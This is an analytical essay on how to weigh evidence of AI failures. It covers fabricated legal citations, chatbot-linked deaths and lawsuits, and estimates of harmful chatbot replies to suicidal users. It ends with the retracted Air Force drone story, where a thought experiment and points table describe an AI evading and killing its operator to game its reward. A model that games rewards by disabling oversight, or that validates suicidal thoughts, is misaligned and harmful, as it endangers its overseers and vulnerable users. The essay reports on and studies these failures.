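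It is also easier to prove that a case does not exist than to prove that an AI system invented it. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in England, and that two judges found the explanation unsatisfactory. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage from the report that attributes the error to AI based on the newspaper's understanding that the reference came from an AI answer during an internet search.

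### From one story to 2,334 decisions

The software developer Willison (2025) had hoped the *Mata* story would deter lawyers from repeating the mistake, but two years later called that assumption naive. By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had started a public database of court decisions about such mistakes. It held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 and 1,455 cases a year later. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

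Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. At his discretion, Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use remained an unconfirmed allegation. He does not try to track every fake citation, and some entries record only a warning, not a punishment.

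Charlotin lists an appeal in Western Australia that ended six weeks before Castel's order in *Mata*, the more famous case. The judges found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with help from a program such as ChatGPT.

Robert gives the number of cases for each quarter of 2026. Subtracting these from the total leaves roughly 940 cases from earlier years.

| Period | Cases in the database, November 2026 |
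|---|---|
| Before 2026 | about 940 |
| January to March 2026 | 462 |
| April to June 2026 | 435 |
| July to September 2026 | 376 |
| October 2026 onwards | 117 so far |

The United States accounts for about two thirds of the entries. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found 1,492 American cases out of 2,184. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there, which partly explains the share. The Law Gazette (2026) reported that he had 59 British cases in June. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker that reached 100 in late October by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

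Most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Among the American entries, Vaquill counts 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These figures do not show which group is more careless with AI, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group filed.

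The database is little help in comparing AI products. For 466 of the 587 American lawyer cases, the entry lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common name among the rest, but a chatbot so widely used would probably be named most often even if it were no worse than its competitors.

### What the count supports

The database shows that the failure recurs in many courts and countries, among professionals who should have known better. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that invented citations occurred before language models but were rare. Closer attention from judges is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise in wholly invented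 cases.

Attention matters more for lesser errors. The legal news site Above the Law quotes an argument that before ChatGPT, courts seldom invoked Rule 11 over lawyers' misquotations and wrong citations, and almost never imposed a penalty. Rule 11 is the federal rule under which Castel sanctioned Schwartz. Many of the cases in Charlotin's database involve errors of this kind. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 cases then in the database, a party had cited a real authority for a claim that the authority did not support. A judge in 2019 might not have commented on some of these errors.

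The case count alone is not enough to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain fabricated citations. The roughly 1,390 cases in 2026 would be one in 100 if people filed 139,000 AI-assisted documents that year, but one in 10,000 if they filed 13.9 million. Both rates include only the fabrications that somebody caught.

Researchers have tried to estimate how many filings used AI, but the results are very uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found a net increase of 9.8% in complaints with AI-like features such as uniform sentence length, and calls its measure a proxy rather than a detector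 of AI use. Paraphrasing can also hide AI text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. These studies also examine complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, while lawyers mostly cite precedents in later briefs, so even a perfect detector would leave AI use in those briefs unmeasured.

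Charlotin himself doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered", and documented fabrications are rare among all court cases. *Pro Se Automation* covers roughly 4.6 million civil cases filed in American federal courts since fiscal year 2005, or about 210,000 a year, excluding those brought by prisoners. State courts receive far more. But this comparison cannot show how often people who draft briefs with AI cite something false.

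The trend is less clear than the table suggests. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that Charlotin said in April 2026 that the rate was still increasing. In October Demir wrote that the cases "keep growing", but a running total grows even when the rate falls. By November the quarterly figures were falling, which Charlotin attributed largely to better models and tools.

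Part of the fall is due to decisions that had not yet been added to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it held only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so about 30 of the additions must have been older decisions. More will probably be added, raising the most recent figures. Late entries are less likely to explain the drop of about 6% between the first and second quarters, because Charlotin has had longer to find those decisions.

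The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If these are replacing invented cases, a smaller share of errors will reach the database, which alone could lower the count. Meanwhile, the number of people likely to rely on a chatbot has grown. *Pro Se Automation* found that the share of these federal cases brought without a lawyer rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

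### How often models invent sources

In a test, researchers know how many citations a model produced, so they can calculate an error rate. Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test and now about a year old.

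Because a brief contains many citations, the share of briefs with at least one fake can be much higher than the share of citations that are fake. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If each document had ten citations and the errors were independent, about half of all documents would contain at least one fake at a rate of 6.57%, and about 12% would at a rate of 1.23%. The real shares would be lower if fakes tend to cluster in the same documents.

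More recent models invent far fewer citations when they can search. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai statutes and checked whether each section they cited existed. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited, while some small models that seldom or never used the tool invented up to 23.8%. The result fits Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline, although a country's statutes are a much smaller body of text to search than American case law.

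Other tests produce much higher figures because they set harder tasks or count more kinds of error. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to recall authorities without search, and 20 of them gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time on the tasks that relied most on recall. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) evaluated commercial research tools that look up legal sources before answering. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the error rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's tool and 43% for GPT-4. These figures date from May 2024 and count mischaracterisations of real cases as errors, so they are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' rates.

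Error rates from tests measure a model's output before anyone has checked it. A case enters Charlotin's database only after a user has missed the error, an opponent or judge has noticed it, and a court has written about it. If every lawyer looked up every citation, the number of court cases would drop towards zero even though the models' error rates had not changed. The count also lags behind the technology because courts take time to rule. Castel's order came almost four months after the brief.

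A trial described by LLRX comes closer to measuring what people would file. In it, Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks. Students who used a tool that retrieves real sources made about as many hallucination-type errors as those who worked without AI.

To measure how often court filings contain fabricated citations, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings. Software can do only part of that work so far. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI systems look for them. A system built on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that more than half of the citations it flagged were sound, so a person would have to look up each flagged citation.

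## Deaths linked to chatbots

Whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death is much harder to establish than whether a court decision exists, which anyone can look up. The answer depends on the person's full exchange with the chatbot, the rest of their life, and what would have happened without the chatbot. The best-known cases have ended in a settlement or are still awaiting trial, so people who draw conclusions from them are relying on unresolved events.

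### Three deaths

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a father of two in his thirties had taken his own life after about six weeks of conversations with "Eliza", a chatbot on an app called Chai. IBM's white paper cites this death. The man had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow showed the newspaper some of the messages, which are reasonably good evidence of what Eliza wrote. She also said that he would still be alive without the chatbot. That is her judgement about the cause, and although she knew him well, she could not know what he would have done if he had never used the app.

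Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that they had released a dangerous product to children and that it caused her son's death. His long use of the app and his death are not in doubt.

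Character.AI defended itself mostly on legal grounds. In a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that *Garcia* was like earlier failed suits over music, films and video games. It claimed that free speech protected the chatbot's output, that product liability law does not cover a service, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty it owed her son. A court could accept any of these arguments without deciding whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

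In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026 CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle this and other families' suits, before any jury had heard the evidence.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his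 family.

OpenAI disputes this account. In its formal answer in November 2025, it argued that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product.

The case is now part of a coordinated group of lawsuits in San Francisco. A judge approved the coordination in February 2026 and paused the cases until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group included 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins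 San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Counting suits is not counting deaths

Not all of the 33 suits involve a death. Fortune (2025) reported on seven suits that lawyers filed together in November 2025 for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died. The motion to coordinate the original group of 12 suits discussed eight suits, only five of which included a wrongful death claim, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex, however, described the 12 as wrongful death lawsuits.

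One event can also lead to several lawsuits. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. They claim that the company failed to tell the authorities about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (Michigan Public, 2026). A murder-suicide led to one case in state court and another in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt the federal case because the state case might not resolve it (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

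The chatbot's alleged role varies widely between cases. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. A count of "chatbot deaths" would combine these cases with the suicides, although a safeguard against one kind of death would do little to prevent the others.

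State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. The defendants moved Florida's case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' secondary claim is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children.

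The eight state suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the evidence. They also differ from the families' claims, because a court could find that OpenAI misled parents about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

### What a complaint, a settlement and a verdict establish

A legal complaint establishes that someone has made an accusation that a court can test. It may also contain good evidence. Attached chat transcripts are far stronger evidence than the complaint's descriptive language, provided the other side does not dispute that they are genuine.

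A ruling that lets a complaint go forward provides almost no evidence about the facts, because the judge assumes for the moment that the plaintiff's account is true. Advocates often overstate what such rulings decide. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, says Conway held that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech". Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that they were speech at that stage, which left the question open.

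A settlement ends the dispute by agreement, without a finding on whether the product caused the death. A company might settle even if it expects to win. Suppose it expects to spend $3 million on a trial, with a 10% chance of losing another $20 million. Its expected cost is $3 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $5 million, so it would save money on average by settling for anything less. It might pay more to keep internal documents out of a public courtroom. A family might accept to avoid years of delay and lawyers arguing over their child's private life.

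*Garcia* shows that two companies preferred paying a settlement to going to trial. Without knowing the terms, outsiders cannot use the amount to estimate, even roughly, how strong the companies thought the case was.

A verdict is better evidence of whether a chatbot contributed to a death, because both sides present evidence under rules and can question each other's experts. But a civil jury only has to find that a claim is more likely than not to be true. In California, where most of the families sued, the plaintiff must usually show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it does not normally count if the same harm would have happened without it.

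A verdict for OpenAI would not necessarily mean that ChatGPT played no part in a death. The company argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and if a court agrees, the product liability claims could fail whatever ChatGPT wrote. A verdict for a family would establish, subject to appeal, that one version of ChatGPT contributed to one death, but not how often this happens.

### Words, contribution and the alternative

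The chatbot's words are the easiest part to establish, because the company has the conversation and the family often does too. One of the suits from November 2025 concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes an approving farewell that ChatGPT sent in response to him shortly before he died. If the transcript is genuine and complete at that point, it takes no expertise to see that the response was wrong.

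Excerpts can still make a chatbot look more or less harmful than it was. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help in *Raine* may be accurate but mean little if ChatGPT also undermined those referrals. KQED reports that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of the sessions that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had with ChatGPT before his death in April 2026. Such a count is easy to check and shows what they discussed, but it doesn't show how the conversations affected him.

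Showing that a chatbot's words contributed to a death requires connecting them to what the person thought and did, such as withdrawing from their family after the chatbot advised it or acting on information it gave them. This may be simpler in the epilepsy case than in the suicides, because investigators could compare the schedule with the doses the woman took and with the medical cause of her death. For a suicide, the months of chatbot use usually also include quarrels, illness, school and other people, any of which could have contributed.

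Lawyers for technology companies will point to those other causes. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether jurors in the separate trials about social media and teenagers' mental health should hear about alleged violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence is relevant, but an earlier cause does not rule out a later one. A bad answer from a chatbot could do the most harm to someone who was already suicidal.

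The hardest question is whether the person would have died anyway, since nobody can observe the same life without the chatbot. Some cases are certainly coincidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023, about 15 per 100,000 people. If 100 million people used chatbots and had the average risk, almost 15,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. A person's use of ChatGPT before their death is therefore very weak evidence that it caused the death. Hours of conversation about the death itself are much stronger evidence, but they still do not establish that the person would otherwise have lived.

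Epidemiologists can estimate the share of deaths in a group that would not have happened without chatbots. If heavy users died by suicide at 1.25 times the rate of otherwise similar people, chatbots would account for (1.25 − 1) / 1.25 = 20% of the deaths among heavy users. At twice the rate, the share would be 50%. It is hard to find otherwise similar people for this comparison, because people in distress seek out chatbots, and heavy users may therefore have been at higher risk before they started using them.

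### From cases to conversations

Mengesha and colleagues estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people who express suicidal thoughts. Such responses are more common than deaths, and estimating how often they occur doesn't require deciding what caused a death. The researchers want to find out whether this harm grew between 2024 and 2025 and whether each conversation became more dangerous.

The analysis begins with a "monitoring question" that has four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event, and the period. Its general form is "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" Here the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage these. The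 period is a calendar year.

A question's wording determines which reports count. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a question about teenagers' completed suicides would fully match few database entries but partially match many, such as those on adults' deaths or teenagers' attempts. A question about conversations captures far more harm but cannot support any claim about deaths.

A language model searched the AIID and found two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reported safety tests, and three were composite reports.

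When Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harms described in the entries instead of counting the entries, the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two composite reports account for nearly all of the increase. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. These reports are a poor basis for a minimum, because OpenAI counted people who might receive a bad response, not people who had received one.

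The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many entries repeated the same story, because the software can count later coverage as a new event. After removing duplicates and composite reports, Mengesha and colleagues had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, which are too few to establish a trend.

There is no public count of the relevant conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combine several partial sources. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. To include users of other chatbots, they divide the number of US users by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to generative AI sites, which fell from about 75% to 60%. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users. Their figure for December 2025 is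 243 million.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Star (2025) adds that such signs appear in 0.05% of messages. Of 850 million users, 0.15% is almost 1.3 million people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues apply the 0.15% to every platform and month. This gives about 51,000 relevant US conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 a week in December 2025. The monthly totals add up to about 4 million conversations for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

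OpenAI had responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rated as "desired" or "undesired". From these ratings, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the default ChatGPT model gave undesired responses in such conversations 60% of the time from January 2024 to July 2025. Their estimate falls to 20% for August and September 2025, after the release of GPT-5, and to 8% from October, after an update. They apply these percentages to all chatbots.

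| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with undesired responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

For 2024 the calculation is 4 million × 0.6 = 2.4 million. For 2025 most of the harm falls in the months before GPT-5. Total harm rose by about two thirds because use tripled, but harm per conversation fell by 44%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the trend as "Mitigating", with medium confidence.

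### How sure the classification is

Mengesha and colleagues also calculate how easily errors in the inputs could change that result. They treat each yearly figure as the middle of a range. They assume that the true figure for harm probably lies between half and twice the estimate, and the true figure for exposure between two thirds and one and a half times the estimate. These widths are rough judgements. They then draw random values from the ranges many times and classify each draw.

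Exposure rises in almost every draw, so the uncertainty is about harm per conversation. With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. The method then penalizes disagreement by subtracting the 14% from the 82% and counting only the remainder, a little under 69%, as classifiable. After dividing this remainder among the classes, Mengesha and colleagues report 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating (which would mean that use and harm per conversation both grew) and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

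The result is sensitive to the guessed widths. If the true harm could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times as much, the same formulas give about 57% for unclassifiable and 31% for mitigating. On the other hand, the method draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out. The figure of 58.6% is therefore more precise than the method justifies, and is best read as "probably, on these assumptions".

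A yearly total also doesn't show changes within the year, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. These approximate monthly figures use the same inputs and assume that the number of users grew linearly between the known dates.

| Month | Relevant conversations | Undesired share | Undesired conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| December 2024 | 470,000 | 60% | 280,000 |
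| July 2025 | 1,080,000 | 60% | 650,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,580,000 | 8% | 130,000 |

By this estimate, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but monthly harm had fallen by December 2025 to less than half its level a year earlier, back to where it was in January 2024. This fall depends entirely on the 8% figure being right.

### One company's numbers, applied to everyone

The 0.15% figure multiplies both harm and exposure, so it cancels when harm is divided by exposure. If the true share were 0.05% or 0.5% in both years, the totals would change a great deal, but harm per conversation would still fall to 0.56 of its earlier level. That result depends on OpenAI's ratings of its own models and on how many conversations took place before and after each update.

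The ratings probably do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which reports related tests, warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Applying a failure rate from hard cases to every conversation probably makes both 2.4 million and 4 million too high. The trend would still hold if failures in easy and hard conversations fell by the same proportion, but nobody outside the company can check whether they did.

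OpenAI's published figures are also inconsistent about the size of the improvement. The drop from 20% to 8% between August and October 2025 is roughly consistent with other reports, such as the rise in compliant responses from 77% to 91% given in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. But the full drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, whereas KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports that clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found only 52% fewer problematic answers.

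A 52% reduction would lower the undesired share from 60% to about 29%. If that had applied from August onwards, harm per conversation for the year would still have fallen, but to about 0.7 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56. Total monthly harm would have risen from 280,000 in December 2024 to around 460,000 in December 2025, instead of falling.

Applying ChatGPT's ratings to other products requires a bigger assumption, which grew over the period as ChatGPT lost market share. Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had not published comparable data for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026. Apps such as Character.AI are much smaller, with 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, but they are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. If no other company had improved and their share of undesired responses had stayed at 60%, harm per conversation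 across all platforms would still have fallen to roughly 0.7 of its earlier level. Using the clinicians' figure for ChatGPT as well, it would have fallen to about 0.8. Harm per conversation would have risen only if other chatbots had become substantially worse.

The weekly total of 243 million users more likely counts accounts than people, since it is over 70% of the US population, including young children. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would then be counted twice. If more people used several chatbots in 2025 than in 2024, the estimate overstates how much exposure grew.

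### A bad response is not a death

This estimate counts each conversation that went wrong as one harm. The 4 million for 2025 might include a response that was too vague about where to find help as well as one that encouraged someone to die, and the estimate gives both equal weight. OpenAI's category of "undesired" responses is also not quite the same as "encouraged or failed to discourage". If a company halved the number of clumsy replies but left the most dangerous ones unchanged, harm per conversation would appear to fall by almost half.

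Counting responses also misses harm that builds up over a conversation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses the 2024 death of a boy who used Character.AI to argue that a relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single turn crosses a safety threshold. It records his death as the reported outcome and does not claim that the app caused it.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, posted on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, a weakness that a test of short conversations would not reveal. It also admitted that it had failed to block some content because its software underestimated the content's severity. Mengesha and colleagues cite the same degradation as a complication and add that later models improved considerably. Users who chose an older model instead of the default would not have benefited from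 those improvements.

The estimate combines teenagers' conversations with adults', so it could improve even if responses to teenagers got worse. In a hypothetical example, adults account for nine in ten conversations and teenagers for the rest. If the rate of bad responses falls from 60% to 30% for adults but rises from 60% to 80% for teenagers, the overall rate still falls from 60% to 35%. Teenagers are a large enough group for this to matter. In a 2025 survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12% used them for emotional support.

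Press coverage overemphasizes teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues observe that most of the high-profile suicides in which people blame a chatbot involve teenagers. But of the five people whose deaths the California motion lists, only Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey were minors. The others were 23, 26 and 48. Someone who knew only the most famous stories might overlook the need to protect adults as well as children.

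Neither the cases nor the estimate accounts for people whom a chatbot helped. Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis would subtract the harm that the systems prevented. For example, a person who talked to a chatbot at night and then called a friend does not file a lawsuit, and the estimate counts the conversation only as harmless.

### What a single case can still show

Unlike an average, a transcript can show how a failure develops, including whether a chatbot gave a crisis number and then returned to the subject, whether it encouraged secrecy, and how its answers changed over weeks. Engineers need that sequence to design safeguards that work across a whole conversation. OpenAI's later update on how ChatGPT recognises risk within and between conversations concerns the same problem.

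Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knew. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". Edelson PC, which represents them, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged it did not alert the police and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. That admission stands whatever a court decides about the cause of the shooting, and it is enough to justify asking when a company should report a user. Measuring how often a model gives undesired responses could not have raised that question.

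A case can also disprove the claim that a problem is solved. Mathias Habib died six months after the update that, according to Mengesha and colleagues, led to 92% desired responses. According to Focal News's description of the complaint, he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. It also allegedly helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If the full transcript confirms this, the failure was still possible with a 15-year-old user in 2026, even if it had become much rarer.

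## Three reports that were withdrawn or disputed

Some other well-known reports of AI failure were later withdrawn or disputed, whereas nobody doubts that the people in the chatbot lawsuits died. In 2023 the press reported that a US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation, but the officer who told the story later said that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. In early 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) seemed to be plotting against humanity on a website called Moltbook, until investigators found that people were behind many of the most striking posts. A few weeks later a newspaper linked an outage at Amazon's cloud business to an AI coding agent, but Amazon blamed user error.

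### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's account by Robinson and Bridgewater, includes his story under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" In his telling, the Air Force was training a drone "in simulation" to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

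The story reached the general press a week later and fell apart overnight.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2023, evening | Vice publishes the story as a simulated test in which a drone "kills" its operator |
| 1 June, 8.37 p.m. | Vice puts quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline and stresses that no real person died |
| 2 June, 12.55 a.m. | Vice adds the Air Force's denial that it ran such a simulation |
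| 2 June, 7.30 a.m. | Vice adds a statement from the Society that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and was describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military |

By then the first version had spread. Channel 4 reported that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, and that Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* reported the test to defence industry readers as if it had taken place.

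When a news outlet corrects a story, copies of the earlier version stay uncorrected. Dillard (2023), in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, examined an Instagram post from 2 June that showed a screenshot of Vice's first headline, without the quotation marks that Vice had added the evening before. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, traced an Instagram video from the same day that retold the whole story as fact. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023) that it is "far, far harder to retract a story" than to put one out, though he acknowledged that several retractions appeared very quickly. None of these accounts includes data on how many readers of the first version later saw a correction, so the claim that the original travelled further rests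 on the surviving copies and the judgement of people like Shanahan.

The reporters reported Hamilton's words accurately. The Air Force said his comments were "taken out of context", but his quoted description of training a drone in simulation is hard to read any other way, and his own explanation that he misspoke is more convincing. But the reporters had no second source. Vice had asked Hamilton's unit for comment and published before it got an answer. Hamilton's job also made him unusually believable. Vice's article then grouped the drone story with the American lawyer who cited invented cases and the Belgian man who died after talking to a chatbot, as instances of "AI going rogue". Those two events had happened, which probably made the drone story easier to believe.

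An outsider cannot completely rule out that somebody once ran such a test. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that press officers at Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure simulation at Hamilton's base in Florida. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, or find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). But Hamilton was the only source and he withdrew the claim, so no evidence remains that the event took place.

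### What a thought experiment can support

Hamilton also said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome". This is an argument that anyone can check without a drone. In an invented example, a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but the operator forbids three of the strikes.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
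|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, with no penalty for doing so | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, with a penalty of 50 | 100 | −50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, with a penalty only for killing the operator | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A system that always picks the highest total kills the operator under the original rules. Once the penalty is in place, it destroys the tower instead. The argument is logically valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are.

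The scenario assumes that the drone can fire without receiving a reply from the operator. If it needed approval before each strike, cutting communications would leave it with no points. The War Zone also asked how a drone that required human approval could have attacked without it, and why its designers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of making such an attack impossible.

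The argument also assumes that training would lead the system to this strategy. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that systems trained with rewards often do surprising things. In his experience, they usually follow instructions too literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring, and rarely understand enough to turn against a controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost. Unlike the drone, that program existed, so it is better evidence for the general worry that a system will find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

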